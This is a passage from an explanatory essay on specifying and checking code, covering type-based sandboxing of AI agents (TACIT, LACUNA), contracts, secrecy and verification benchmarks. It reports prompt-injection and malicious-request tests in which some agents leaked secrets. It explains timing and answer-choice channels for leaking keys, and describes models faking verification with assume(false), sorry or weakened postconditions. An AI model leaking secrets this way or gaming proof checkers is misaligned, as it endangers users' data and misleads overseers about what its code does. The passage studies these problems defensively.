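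The method also benefited from being used selectively. The checker doesn't cover all of TypeScript, so Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely and applied the constraint only when the result failed to compile. In *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026) applied the constraint from the first token of every attempt, with the same six models and about 100,000 generated programs. The models produced more correct programs without the constraint in all but two configurations, where the difference wasn't significant. At the lowest randomness setting, Qwen2.5 32B solved 82.3 percent of HumanEval without the constraint and 72.3 percent with it.

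The damage came from valid programs that the checker rejected. TypeScript lets a function call another one defined later in the file, but this checker doesn't. In one case, a model had written "is" and was about to call isPalindrome, a helper it would normally define later. The checker blocked that name, so the model instead called isNaN, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number, and the resulting program was well typed but wrong. When the smallest model wrote without the checker, 4,231 of its programs compiled, and the checker would have rejected 982 of them.

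Biagiola and colleagues also tried TOML, a configuration language simple enough for a complete checker. The constraint helped there, by 2.5 percent for a 32-billion-parameter model and by up to 54 percent for a 2-billion-parameter one. When they removed features from that checker, correctness fell by as much as 97 percent. A checker that permits only part of the language can therefore be worse than none. It is safer to let the model finish, then run the real compiler and send back any errors, as the systems described below do.

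### Types for what code can touch

In most languages, the signature of `take` also doesn't show side effects. Before returning, the implementation could write the client's name to a file, send it to another company's server or delete every balance.

Some type systems cover more than a function's inputs and outputs. Rust's ownership types, for example, also cover access to memory. Capture checking, an experimental feature of Scala 3, covers files, networks and other resources. It builds on capabilities, which ordinary capability systems check at run time. Capture checking also records them in types, so the compiler can work out in advance which ones a piece of code might use.

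The record is called a capture set. Suppose f is a capability for one file. A function that accepts text, writes it to f and returns nothing has this type:

Text ->{f} Unit

The braces hold the capture set, and Unit is the type for "nothing useful to return". The plain arrow, Text -> Unit, has an empty capture set, so the function is pure and can't use any capabilities. The double arrow, Text => Unit, lets the function use any capability.

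A capture set is an upper limit, so a function may use less than its type allows. Code that uses only f can stand in where the interface permits f and the network, but not the other way round. This is the same inclusion that defines satisfying a specification, applied to resources. For the rate limiter, a person could write:

take: (Text, Int) ->{clock, balances} Bool

An implementation that opens a network connection will not compile against this type. That holds for every input, whoever wrote the code. But the type allows any operation that the capabilities offer. If the balances capability includes one that deletes all the records, the implementation may call it.

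Wrapping a capability in another object doesn't hide it. *What's in the Box* (Xu, Bračevac and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a logger that writes to a file and to the console. Its type names both, and so does the type of any function that uses the logger. Lists are harder, because a list can contain functions that use the console. Checking whether such a list is empty uses no capability, but taking out the first function and calling it uses the console. The compiler treats the elements as sealed in boxes and counts their capabilities only when code opens a box. This works because of parametricity, which means that generic code can't look inside its elements, so their capabilities don't matter until other code uses them.

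Xu and colleagues converted Scala's standard collections library, about 30,000 lines, and changed less than 5 percent of it. Almost 90 percent of the function signatures stayed the same.

### An agent that handles secrets it can't read

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that uses capture checking to restrict AI agents. The agent submits short Scala programs to a server instead of calling tools such as file access directly. The server compiles the programs with capture checking and runs only those that pass.

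In one of their scenarios, an agent has to compare confidential contracts and summarise the differences. The agent runs on a model in somebody else's data centre, and the contents of the contracts must not reach that model. A file-access rule can't express this restriction, because the agent's program has permission to read the contracts and the agent has permission to communicate with its model. The harm comes from passing data from the contracts to the model.

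TACIT returns each secret inside a wrapper called Classified. The agent's main way to use the contents is an operation called map, which applies a function to them and wraps the result again. Its signature is roughly:

map: (T -> U) → Classified[U]

The plain arrow in map's signature limits it to pure functions. The agent can count the words in a contract or convert them to capitals, and the result stays wrapped. It can't print the text, save it or send it anywhere, because a function that did so would have a capability in its capture set. In one test run, an agent read a GitHub access key and passed map a function that would have printed it. The compiler reported that the function used a capability where the signature required a pure function, and the program never ran.

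Pure functions of this kind can't summarise a contract, so TACIT also provides access to a second model that runs locally. It accepts wrapped text and returns a wrapped answer. When a program prints a wrapped value, the person sees the contents in a separate channel, and the agent sees only the word "Classified" and asterisks.

Permissions also expire. To read files, the agent calls requestFileSystem with a folder and a block of code, and the block receives a capability for that folder. Suppose the block returns a function that would read a file after the permission has ended. That function's type would have to include the file capability. But the type of the block's result has to make sense outside the block, where the capability doesn't exist, so the compiler rejects the program. If the agent instead asks for a path outside the folder, the compiler doesn't catch it, and TACIT detects and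 stops it only when the program runs.

### What the guarantee rests on

Casts and reflection would ruin this scheme, as they do parametricity. A cast could relabel a function that writes to a file as a pure one. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in a restricted form of Scala called safe mode, which has six rules:

- It forbids unchecked casts and unchecked pattern matches.
- It forbids a library module of deliberately unsafe features.
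- It forbids the annotation that silences the compiler's warnings about unchecked code.
- It forbids reflection at run time.
- It requires capture checking, including for changes to data, and strict tracking of null values.
- It lets code use global objects and functions only if they are implemented safely themselves.

As an exception to the last rule, a library author can mark a module as safe even though it breaks the rules inside, and the compiler doesn't check that claim. For instance, a cache of earlier results has to change hidden data, but callers can't observe the change.

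Such modules belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold but isn't checked. TACIT's trusted base also includes the Scala compiler, the system that runs the compiled code, TACIT's own library and the local model. The reusable part of the library is about 1,000 lines. The agent's model, the code it writes and anything it reads are outside the trusted base. Odersky and colleagues assume that the agent's model may be fully cooperating with an attacker.

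An exception is an error that interrupts a program and usually carries a message, so a function inside map could leak the secret by putting it in that message. Safe mode can't forbid exceptions, since they also come from division by zero or a lack of memory. Instead, TACIT catches them at run time with Try, a standard Scala construct that turns an exception into an ordinary value, which TACIT can then wrap. As a result, if a function inside map fails, TACIT hides the error from everyone, even when the failure is accidental. The program appears to have worked, and the user receives an empty message. In one set of experiments, the agent's instructions included a long warning against throwing exceptions there.

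Try itself turned out to have the wrong type. It runs some code and stores either the result or the exception, and its signature described the stored value as pure. But a program that later retrieves the result can rethrow the stored exception, which uses a capability to throw. Pham, Bračevac and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Classifying Capabilities (Extended Version)* by sorting capabilities into kinds, so that the type can record that Try keeps only the control-flow capabilities of the code it ran. They checked the proofs for their extended system in the proof checker Lean. The flaw concerned exceptions, not files, but it shows that a signature in the trusted base can be wrong for years while programs still compile against it.

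Lean proofs also cover the core rules of capture checking in small model languages, but they don't cover the Scala compiler. Odersky and colleagues say that safe mode still needs its own proof.

### Does it work in practice?

Odersky and colleagues tested the protection on a sample software project with a folder of secrets, including access keys and confidential documents. They wrote 12 ordinary tasks and combined each with 10 prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material the agent reads to divert it from its task. Another 11 tasks were malicious requests from the user, five direct and six relying on a false story, such as an emergency that required the keys. They ran each of the 131 trials twice, once with the secrets in the Classified wrapper and once with them as plain text. They counted a trial as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

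| Model | Secrets | Leaks in 120 injection trials | Leaks in 11 malicious requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Plain text | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Wrapped | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Plain text | 3 | 8 |

The injections were a weak test, since even without the wrapper they succeeded only 3 times in 240 trials. Most of the evidence comes from just 11 malicious requests. The result for MiniMax M2.5 is still striking, because the model leaked secrets in 8 of 11 cases without the compiler check and in none with it. Zero leaks is also the result we would expect from the design, and the compiler's error messages show why particular attempts failed.

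The wrapper didn't make the agents less useful. Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the ordinary tasks with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without. Odersky and colleagues suspect that Sonnet's gap is partly an artifact of the set-up, since it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection.

They also tested TACIT on AgentDojo, an existing collection of injection attacks on agents that handle banking, office work, messaging and travel. In 1,926 trials with two models, only one attack succeeded. The agent booked the hotel the user asked for but also quoted its reviews, in which the attacker had planted a recommendation for another hotel. The policy allowed the agent to show reviews, so no type was violated. The paper describes the agents' usefulness as comparable to that of CaMeL, an earlier defence that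 tracks data as a program runs. That is generous for o4-mini-high, which completed 52.9 percent of the office tasks under TACIT and 81.4 percent under CaMeL. On travel tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 64.3 percent under TACIT and 1.4 percent under CaMeL.

The remaining experiments tested whether agents work worse when they have to write typed Scala. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary tool calls. On 300 real software bugs, MiniMax M2.5 fixed 41.7 percent instead of 43.3 percent. In the customer service tests, at most 8 percent of the programs needed another attempt after a compile error.

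*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from the same group, in which a program can leave a gap where it needs a value and state only the value's type. When execution reaches the gap, a model writes code to fill it, and the compiler checks that code against the surrounding program before any of it runs. In one example, the generated code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns text where the gap requires a number. The compiler rejects all of the generated code, so the balance stays at 100. If the error were caught only when the faulty line ran, the 50 would already have been subtracted.

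On 392 customer service tasks, an agent built this way on DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.0 percent, compared with 90.0 percent for the same model with ordinary tool calls. That is a large difference, although the paper describes the results as "on par". A weaker model had 89 percent of its programs rejected on telephone support tasks and made little progress. Rejecting bad code keeps it from running but doesn't help a model write good code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that models have seen less Scala than Python, so the disadvantage may shrink as models improve.

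### What well-typed code can still do

On AgentDojo, eight injections succeeded against LACUNA in about 1,900 trials. Capture checking limits what code can reach, but a developer still has to set those limits, and Zhao and colleagues explain that the protection is exactly as tight as the permissions the developer grants. If a task requires the agent to send email, an attacker who influences the agent can have it send the wrong email, and the code will still type-check.

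External commands leave a larger gap. Scala's types don't constrain a program that the agent starts outside Scala, so the only remaining guarantee is that the command is on a permitted list. Odersky and colleagues give git diff and sbt as examples of safe commands. sbt seems a poor choice, because it is a build tool that runs code from the project's build files. An agent that can edit those files can then use sbt to run any code. They do recommend combining TACIT with a sandbox, which restricts the whole process from outside.

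None of these types limits running time or memory. A `take` that waits four seconds before each answer has the same type as a fast one, and so does a `take` that stores every request until the machine runs out of memory. A pure function can loop forever. Researchers have designed type systems that bound running time, but no widely used language has one, so people set limits outside the type system. Because the types don't distinguish a long job from an endless one, LACUNA caps how deeply the model's code can call the model again and how many times it can retry.

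Running time can also leak secrets. A function inside map can't print an access key, but it can loop for ten seconds if the key's first bit is 1 and return immediately if it is 0. An agent that can time its own programs learns one bit from each call, so a 256-bit key would take 256 calls. Odersky and colleagues exclude such channels from TACIT's guarantees.

Finally, both papers say plainly that their types don't address wrong answers. *LACUNA* puts it this way: "Well-typed is not correct." A rate limiter with the capture set {clock, balances} can't send client names to a stranger, but it can still ignore the clock and the balances and answer yes every time. Zhao and colleagues propose to let types carry conditions as well, such as a number that must lie within a certain range. With a condition that relates the answer to the client's balance, the checker could reject the limiter that always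 says yes, but somebody would first have to write down what the right answer is.

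## What can a contract rule out, and what does it leave free?

A contract is one way to specify the right answer, though most real-world code has no formal contract. The signature of `take` limits its answers to yes and no, whereas a postcondition can specify how each answer depends on the number of tokens requested and on every earlier call. A good contract excludes nearly every wrong rate limiter. Most contracts exclude fewer, and even one that describes the answers correctly can allow code that leaks a secret.

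### Hoare triples

In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for contracts that works on code of any size, down to a single line. A Hoare triple has the form

{P} s {Q}

and means that if condition P holds before the code s runs, condition Q holds afterwards. Hoare's original version applied only when s finishes, so a program that looped forever satisfied every triple. Modern tools usually require the code to finish as well.

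Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues (2026) explain in *ATLAS* how this works in Dafny, a programming language with built-in contracts. Dafny works backwards from Q to the weakest precondition, the exact condition under which s will finish with Q true. If P implies that condition, the triple holds. The automatic solver Z3 checks the implication.

Take the limiter's rule that a balance never goes above 10. When a request succeeds, the code runs

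balance := balance − n

For the balance to be at most 10 after this line, balance − n must be at most 10 before it. The code reaches the line only if the balance is at least n, and the balance was at most 10 to begin with. Those two conditions aren't enough, because if the balance is 9 and n is −3, the line sets the balance to 12.

No change to the code can fix this, because the rules contradict each other. One rule requires the code to answer yes and subtract −3 tokens from the balance, and another forbids the result. Adding the precondition n ≥ 0 lets the proof succeed. Attempting the proof revealed a case that whoever wrote the rules had not considered, and nobody had to think of negative numbers beforehand.

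### Obligations on both sides

Bertrand Meyer, who designed the programming language Eiffel, turned such conditions into a method for building whole programs, which he called design by contract. *Better Specifications, Better Code* (Gidey, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists its parts as preconditions, postconditions and invariants. If the caller meets the precondition, the implementation must satisfy the postcondition. An invariant is a property that must hold at chosen points throughout a program's run, such as a balance being between 0 and 10.

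A contract determines which function is at fault for an error. *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution* (Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one function requires a number of at least 0 and another calls it with z − 10 without checking z. The paper's tool reports the error against the caller, even though the called function received the bad number.

In 1994 Barbara Liskov and Jeannette Wing worked out when one implementation can safely replace another that has a different contract, a relation called behavioural subtyping. The replacement's precondition may be weaker but not stronger, and its postcondition may be stronger but not weaker. A limiter that handles negative requests by refusing them all can safely replace one that requires n ≥ 0. A replacement that requires n ≤ 5 is unsafe because existing callers may ask for 8. Both replacements have the same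 signature as the original, so a type checker can't tell them apart.

Liskov and Wing also restricted how an object's state may change over time. Suppose the new limiter adds an operation that refills a client's balance at once. Callers of the old limiter could assume that a client who had just spent ten tokens would have at most five after five seconds. They can no longer assume that, even though `take` hasn't changed.

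### The rate limiter's contract

In the contract below, level(c) is client c's balance when the limiter last updated it, last(c) is the time of that update, and now is the time of the call. Every client starts with a level of 10. The quantity avail is what the client can spend, worked out from the values before the call:

avail = min(10, level(client) + now − last(client))

The contract for take(client, n), which returns ok, is then:

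- Requires: n ≥ 0.
- Ensures (1): ok is true exactly when avail ≥ n.
- Ensures (2): level(client) is avail − n if ok is true, and avail otherwise.
- Ensures (3): last(client) = now.
- Ensures (4): level(c) and last(c) are unchanged for every other client c.
- Modifies (5): level and last, and nothing else.

This agrees with the informal rules on the earlier example, in which a client takes 8 tokens and then asks twice for 4.

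| Wrong implementation | How a caller could expose it | Clause it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | Ask for 11 tokens | 1 |
| Resets each balance to 10 once a minute | Take 10, wait five seconds within the same minute, ask for 5 | 1 |
| Lets unused tokens pile up overnight | Ask for 11 in the morning | 1 |
| Charges for refused requests | With 3 tokens left, ask for 4, then at once for 3 | 2 |
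| Keeps one balance for everybody | Let Alice take 10, then let Bob ask for 1 | 4 |
| Empties the client's shopping basket | Make any call and look in the basket | 5 |

The second row is one of the readings that the prompt "allows bursts of ten" left open. The contract closes it.

The contract still leaves much open. As before, the program doesn't have to store levels, and it may take four seconds to give each answer. The contract also assumes that the clock never runs backwards. If somebody sets the clock back by an hour, a client with 10 tokens drops to −3,590 and has to wait an hour for service. No caller can prevent that, so the requirement on the clock is an assumption about the machine, not a precondition. The contract also describes only one call at a time, so it doesn't specify what happens when two calls overlap.

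### Checking calls or proving code

A program can check its own contract as it runs. It evaluates the precondition before each call and the postcondition after it, and stops with an error if either is false. This needs no proof and works in almost any language. But it finds a fault only when a real call triggers it, which may be a customer's call, and some clauses are slow to check. Clause 1 takes one comparison, while clause 4 takes two million after every call if the limiter has a million other clients.

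A proof covers every call in advance and adds no run-time overhead, but somebody has to supply it. Solvers like Z3 need the most help with loops, because a person or a model has to find a loop invariant, a condition that stays true through every pass. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 programming-contest problems with specifications, code and proofs for Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. The longest program has 334 lines and the longest proof has 1,769.

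Symbolic execution lies between the two. CrossHair, the tool that Granberry and colleagues used, runs Python code on symbols that stand for unknown values. It records the conditions along each path through the code, then uses Z3 to look for values that meet the precondition but break the postcondition. Any values it finds give a concrete failing call. Finding none is good evidence that the code meets its contract, but rarely a proof.

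They had an agent write contracts for 5,406 functions in 11 open-source web applications, along with a stand-in for each application's database. CrossHair could then run 81 percent of the functions, though it explored only 3.6 percent of them exhaustively. The whole process found 1,050 bugs, each confirmed by a test on the original application. Only 221 of these came from CrossHair. The agent had noticed the other 829 while it was writing the contracts, so working out what each function ought to do was more productive than checking whether it did it. (The same model, asked simply to read the code for bugs, found 1,824, but missed 312 of the 1,050.)

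A proof also covers only the calls that its statement mentions. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small library that reads data in chunks. A proof shows that a test program never crashes on any input up to 64 megabytes, but the program only opens the data, reads once and closes it. The library limits each chunk to the total size of the data instead of what remains, and this bug appears only on the second read. A caller who reads 40 bytes twice from 64 bytes of data gets 16 bytes from beyond the end. A contract for the read operation, proved for every starting position, would have caught the bug.

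### Sorted, but empty

A natural postcondition for a sorting function is that no element of the output is larger than a later one. The function that always returns an empty list, which passed the property-based test for sorting, also satisfies this postcondition. So does a function that always returns three zeros. The contract needs a second clause requiring the output to be a permutation of the input, meaning that it has the same elements the same number of times. With both clauses, the only acceptable output for the list 7, 4, 7 is 4, 7, 7. The second clause alone would allow a function to return its input unsorted.

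Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) built *AlgoVeri*, a benchmark of 77 textbook algorithms, each with the same contract in three languages. To test the contracts for a sample of the hardest algorithms, they removed one clause at a time and showed that each removal allowed unwanted programs to satisfy the contract. This test can detect redundant clauses but not missing ones.

Even expert reviewers miss such clauses. After reviewing their specifications, Xie and colleagues introduced errors into correct programs to generate wrong outputs, then checked whether each postcondition rejected those outputs. Sixty postconditions accepted at least one wrong output. In one problem, the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. The postcondition did not require each answer to be either −1 or non-negative, so it accepted −9 and −8.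 The tool that ran these checks could handle only 85 percent of the postconditions, and people reviewed the rest by hand.

A contract that fully determines the output still leaves the choice of algorithm free. Bubble sort and merge sort satisfy the same contract, although bubble sort is too slow to be practical on a list of ten million items. According to *P³* (2026), agents working on two benchmarks with no speed requirement sometimes met the specification with exponential-time algorithms. Running the code can expose such programs. For one set of programming problems, *AxDafny* (2026) adds a second evaluation that translates its agent's verified Dafny solutions into Python and runs them on the original tests.

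### What must stay the same

The last two clauses of the limiter's contract are frame conditions, which specify what an operation leaves unchanged. They are easy to forget, because people reading "take three tokens from Alice" assume that Bob's balance won't change. Without clause 4, an implementation could empty Bob's balance whenever Alice made a request and still satisfy the contract.

*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) includes a specification for a bank which says that, in any ledger, creating an account that doesn't yet exist must give it a balance of zero. An implementation that deleted all the other accounts whenever it opened a new one would satisfy this specification. Vero constrains each operation with several specifications, so another one may forbid the deletion.

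Nobody can list everything an operation leaves unchanged, so contracts in verification languages list what it may change instead. A Dafny method, for example, may change only the existing objects that its contract lists. Rust's ownership types provide much of the same protection. Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, rely on this when they translate Rust into Lean, where functions can't change anything. They turn an argument that the Rust function may modify into an input value and an output value, which is valid because no other code can access the argument while the function runs.

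These frame conditions cover a program's memory. The contract usually can't cover files or the network, so capture sets or a sandbox have to restrict access to them.

### A secret inside the rules

Suppose a contract allows an operation to return either 0 or 1, and its author doesn't care which. An implementation with access to a secret key could return one bit of the key and still satisfy the contract.

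Here are three implementations that do, with each run written as the key bit followed by the answer:

| Implementation | Possible runs | Answers if the key bit is 0 | Answers if it is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always returns 0 | (0,0), (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| Returns the key bit | (0,0), (1,1) | 0 | 1 |

Anyone who sees an answer from the program in the bottom row learns the key bit, even though both of its runs are also possible runs of the coin-flipping program, which reveals nothing. The leak comes from the absence of the coin-flipping program's other two runs, not from either run on its own. When the coin-flipping program returns 1, the key bit could be either 0 or 1, and the program in the bottom row removes one of those possibilities.

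It lacks the property that security researchers call noninterference, which requires that what an outsider can see doesn't depend on the secret. The last two columns of the table therefore have to match. Refinement is the step from a specification to a more definite program that satisfies it. Kammüller (2024) notes in *Security Engineering in IIIf, Part II* that refinement doesn't always preserve noninterference. In this "refinement paradox", a specification that reveals nothing can have an implementation that reveals everything without doing anything the specification forbids.

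Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, supplied the vocabulary that explains it. Let T be the set of all runs that a program can have. An ordinary property is a set of acceptable runs, and the program has the property when

T ⊆ property

If a program has such a property, then so does any program with fewer runs. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable sets of runs, and the program has it when

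T ∈ hyperproperty

Removing runs can violate secrecy. The set of all four runs is acceptable, but the subset (0,0), (1,1) is not. The definition of satisfying a specification, behaviours(P) ⊆ allowed(S), tests each run separately, so it can't express secrecy. Kestrel Institute's *Hyperproperties Project* concludes that developers can refine a secure system into an insecure one.

Besides secrecy, Clarkson and Schneider mention service level agreements. A promise that the average answer takes under five milliseconds concerns all runs together. If a specification allows runs of one millisecond and runs of eight, an implementation that always takes eight meets the specification but breaks the promise.

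Even the lookup contract leaves enough freedom to leak a key. A search for 7 in the list 7, 4, 7 may return the first position or the third. An implementation could return the first when the next bit of the key is 0 and the third when it is 1, leaking one bit per call, as a timed loop can. A tester who compared every answer with the contract would find no fault. The wording of an error message and the order of search results leave far more room for leaks.

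One remedy is to remove the choice, for instance by requiring the first position. A more general one is to require that any two runs with the same public inputs give the same visible answers, whatever the secret. Refinement only removes runs, which can't create a new pair that violates this requirement, so the requirement survives refinement. Clarkson and Schneider proved the same for all requirements of this kind, which they call safety hyperproperties. However, the requirement also forbids the harmless coin-flipper. Kammüller adopts Carroll Morgan's solution, which narrows the definition of refinement so that it preserves secrecy. For most programs it is simpler to keep the key away from code that doesn't need it.

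### Can models write code that meets a contract?

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, use "vericoding" to mean writing both a program and a proof that it satisfies a given formal specification. They assembled 12,504 specifications and tested nine models, mostly with five attempts per task. The best single model for each language solved 67.5 percent of tasks in Dafny, 30.9 percent in Verus and 17.9 percent in Lean. The usually quoted figures of 82, 44 and 27 percent are higher because they count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it.

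Some of those successes were easier than they look. The researchers inspected a sample by hand and found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations. Models gave trivial solutions to weak specifications, which is the correct response to the task as set.

Results have since improved sharply. In May 2026, Xie and colleagues gave models a finished program and its specification and asked for a Verus proof. GPT-5.5, the best of ten models, solved 13.8 percent of the problems on the first attempt. In October, Serbanuta and colleagues translated the programs and specifications from the same benchmark into 1,325 theorems in Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved all of them. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

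The two set-ups differ, since GPT-5.5 had a single try and Opus could test drafts in Lean without limit. The change of language doesn't explain much, because Opus also followed the benchmark's own Verus procedure on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs and failed on only one. The proofs don't require the largest models either. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small, cheap model, proved all ten theorems in a sample at medium effort, for about 50 cents each.

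Those programs are short, and in that task somebody else had already written the code. *Vero* tests agents on 43 whole projects, with 743 operations to implement and 2,705 specifications to prove. In August 2026 the best agent completed 27 of the projects, and ten were too hard for every agent that Ye and colleagues tried. Agents were free to choose the implementation, which sometimes helped them avoid a difficult proof by writing a simpler program that met the same specifications. This is legitimate. The same freedom hurt them on the harder projects, where they rewrote one part and broke the proofs of other parts.

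If short functions keep getting easier to prove, the main difficulty will be writing the contract. Lim and colleagues argue that the bottleneck has already shifted from proving code to deciding what to prove about it.

### Can models write the contract?

In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) tested this with a task they call NL2Contract. A model receives a Python function's name, parameters and description, but not its code, and writes a precondition and a postcondition. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and the open-weight CodeQwen 2.5 on 164 standard problems.

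A contract can be unsound or incomplete. It is unsound if it rejects a correct program or lets callers pass inputs that the function was never meant to handle. It is incomplete if it accepts a wrong program. To measure incompleteness, the researchers used mutants, which were wrong solutions that an earlier version of ChatGPT had written for the same problems. The median was 55 mutants per problem.

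| Model | Contracts that were sound on the first try | Sound contracts that also rejected every mutant | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.1% | 29.9% | 73.0% |
| GPT-4o | 72.8% | 25.2% | 73.7% |
| CodeQwen 2.5 | 66.7% | 12.9% | 69.1% |

Models mostly wrote contracts that were true of the correct program, but most of these contracts were too weak to exclude every wrong program. For example, when asked only for a postcondition for a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number, a model required the answer to be prime and to divide the number. It didn't require the answer to be the largest such factor, so a program that returns 2 for 12 passes, although the right answer is 3.

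Neither figure is exact. Richter and Wehrheim counted a contract as sound if CrossHair found no counterexample within 60 seconds, which inflates the models' scores. CrossHair also missed some mutants that the contracts excluded. When the researchers supplied inputs known to trigger each bug, the share of GPT-5's sound contracts that caught every mutant rose from 29.9 to 39.5 percent. The models they tested also date from 2025. In Xie and colleagues' tests the following May, GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 57.2 percent of the contest problems and acceptable ordinary code for 97.5 percent.

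A missing clause is also the hardest fault to notice later, because a postcondition that asserts too little produces no counterexample. Granberry and colleagues point out that the other mistakes in a contract, such as a postcondition that is too strong or a precondition that is too loose, tend to produce one that somebody can examine.

Contracts might still help the model that writes the code by having it work out the problem first. Gidey and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 1,007 contest problems with five small open-weight models. Each model solved between 1 and 10 more problems when it wrote a contract before the program, a gain of 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points. The researchers then trained each model to write better contracts and had it check and repair them, which raised the total gain to between 1.5 and 3.3 points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite improved most, from 147 problems to 180.

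These effects are small and may not come from the contracts themselves. The study did not test whether having the model write an ordinary plan of similar length would produce the same effects. A contract that a model derives from the task description also adds no information about what the person wanted.

The quality of the contract seems to matter more than its presence. The models solved 25 to 36 percent of the problems when human reviewers judged the contract correct, and at most 19 percent when it had a wrong, vague or missing clause. But Gidey and colleagues acknowledge that easy problems are easier both to specify and to solve, so some of that difference would exist without any contracts. The models were also poor at judging which of their own contracts needed repair. The best of the five was right 61 percent of the time.

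### Proving something else

A model that can't prove a program correct can satisfy a proof checker in other ways, such as assuming the conclusion. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the triple {false} s {Q} holds for every program s and every condition Q. In Dafny or Verus, a model can insert the line `assume(false)` and then prove that a limiter that allows every request meets all five clauses. In Lean, it can write `sorry`, a placeholder for any missing proof.

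The model can also change the contract. Bursuc and colleagues list replacing a postcondition with `true`, which every program that finishes satisfies. Adding a precondition that no caller can meet works just as well, because the contract then never applies.

Models do this in practice. In *AlgoVeri*, Dafny accepted Gemini 3 Flash's programs for 55.8 percent of the problems, but the figure fell to 40.3 percent after another model screened out programs that didn't do what the task asked. Zhao and colleagues found that some of the screened-out solutions assumed a contradiction, while others were valid proofs of a simpler algorithm than the one requested, which satisfied the contract as written.

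A ban on assumptions is harder to apply outside benchmarks. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut, 2026) deals with doubly linked lists, in which each element points both forwards and backwards. These are so hard to formalise that a verification can easily end up relying on unproved axioms and `assume` statements, each of which adds to the trusted base. The paper presents instructions for agents that keep the number of these assumptions down.

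When a person has fixed the contract beforehand, the defence is mechanical. Serbanuta and colleagues accept a proof only if the program and theorem are byte-for-byte identical to the originals and Lean reports no axioms beyond its three standard ones. Ye and colleagues copy only the agent's work in the marked regions into a fresh project, so edits elsewhere have no effect. They also check for a Lean annotation that makes the compiled program run different code from the definition the proof is about, because the proof can then be valid for code that never runs.

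The problem is harder in ATLAS, a system that Bakšys and colleagues built, because a model writes the contract too. ATLAS turns contest problems with known solutions into verified Dafny programs, 2,751 so far, as training data for other models. The researchers noticed that when a model repaired errors in a draft contract, the contract's postconditions grew weaker with each round.

ATLAS therefore tests each draft contract against known examples. For a function that decides whether a text is a palindrome, one example is the input "aba" with the answer yes. ATLAS uses Dafny to try to prove first that the contract allows yes for this input, and then that it allows no. If the second proof succeeds, the contract is too weak.

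ATLAS then freezes the contract, and a model writes the code and the proof. The researchers would have preferred to keep the model away from the contract, but models struggled to produce the code without restating it. So ATLAS lets them restate it and compares the result with the original. Every precondition must be unchanged, and every original postcondition must still be there, though the model may add more postconditions. This is stricter than Liskov and Wing's rule, which would also let the model drop a precondition.

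The comparison also covers helper definitions. The palindrome contract requires the answer to agree with a helper called isStringPalindrome. If a model could redefine that helper to be true of every text, it could change the contract's meaning without changing its wording. In the example that Bakšys and colleagues print, the helper also has its own postcondition that spells out the comparison of letters, so a false definition would fail to verify. The tests with known answers cover only the inputs in the examples, so a contract that is too weak for other inputs can pass them all and be frozen with the gap still in it.

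## Why do race conditions slip past an interface?

The limiter's contract describes one call at a time, but a real limiter serves many callers at once, so one call can begin before another has finished. This can cause race conditions, which are faults where the result depends on the order in which simultaneous operations run. The limiter can have a race condition even if every call, taken alone, does what the contract requires.

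### Twelve tokens from a balance of ten

Suppose the code for `take` reads the client's balance, compares it with n, writes the reduced balance and answers yes. Alice has 10 tokens, and two of her requests, A and B, each ask for 6 at almost the same moment. (Over a few microseconds the refill doesn't matter.)

| Step | Call A | Call B | Stored balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 10 | | 10 |
| 2 | | Reads 10 | 10 |
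| 3 | Writes 10 − 6 | | 4 |
| 4 | Answers yes | | 4 |
| 5 | | Writes 10 − 6 | 4 |
| 6 | | Answers yes | 4 |

Alice has spent 12 tokens out of 10, and the limiter still records a balance of 4, which she can spend as well.

Each call satisfies the contract when checked on its own. A began with 10 tokens available, so it had to return yes (clause 1) and end with the level at 4 (clause 2), and it did both. B also began with 10 available, returned yes and ended with the level at 4. A program that checked its own contract at the start and end of every call would report no violation.

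The same check would reject correct code. If calls A and B ask for 3 tokens each and a correct limiter handles A first, the balance goes from 10 to 7 to 4. The balance was 10 when B began and 4 when it ended, but clause 2 requires a final balance of 7. Clause 4 fails whenever Bob spends a token during one of Alice's calls, because it requires his balance to stay the same.

Preconditions and postconditions describe the state before and after a call, on the assumption that nothing else changes it in between. *Linearizability* (Herlihy and Wing, 1990) explains that these conditions define an operation's meaning when a single process makes one call at a time. When several processes call it at once, someone also has to define what overlapping calls may do.

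### Data races and race conditions

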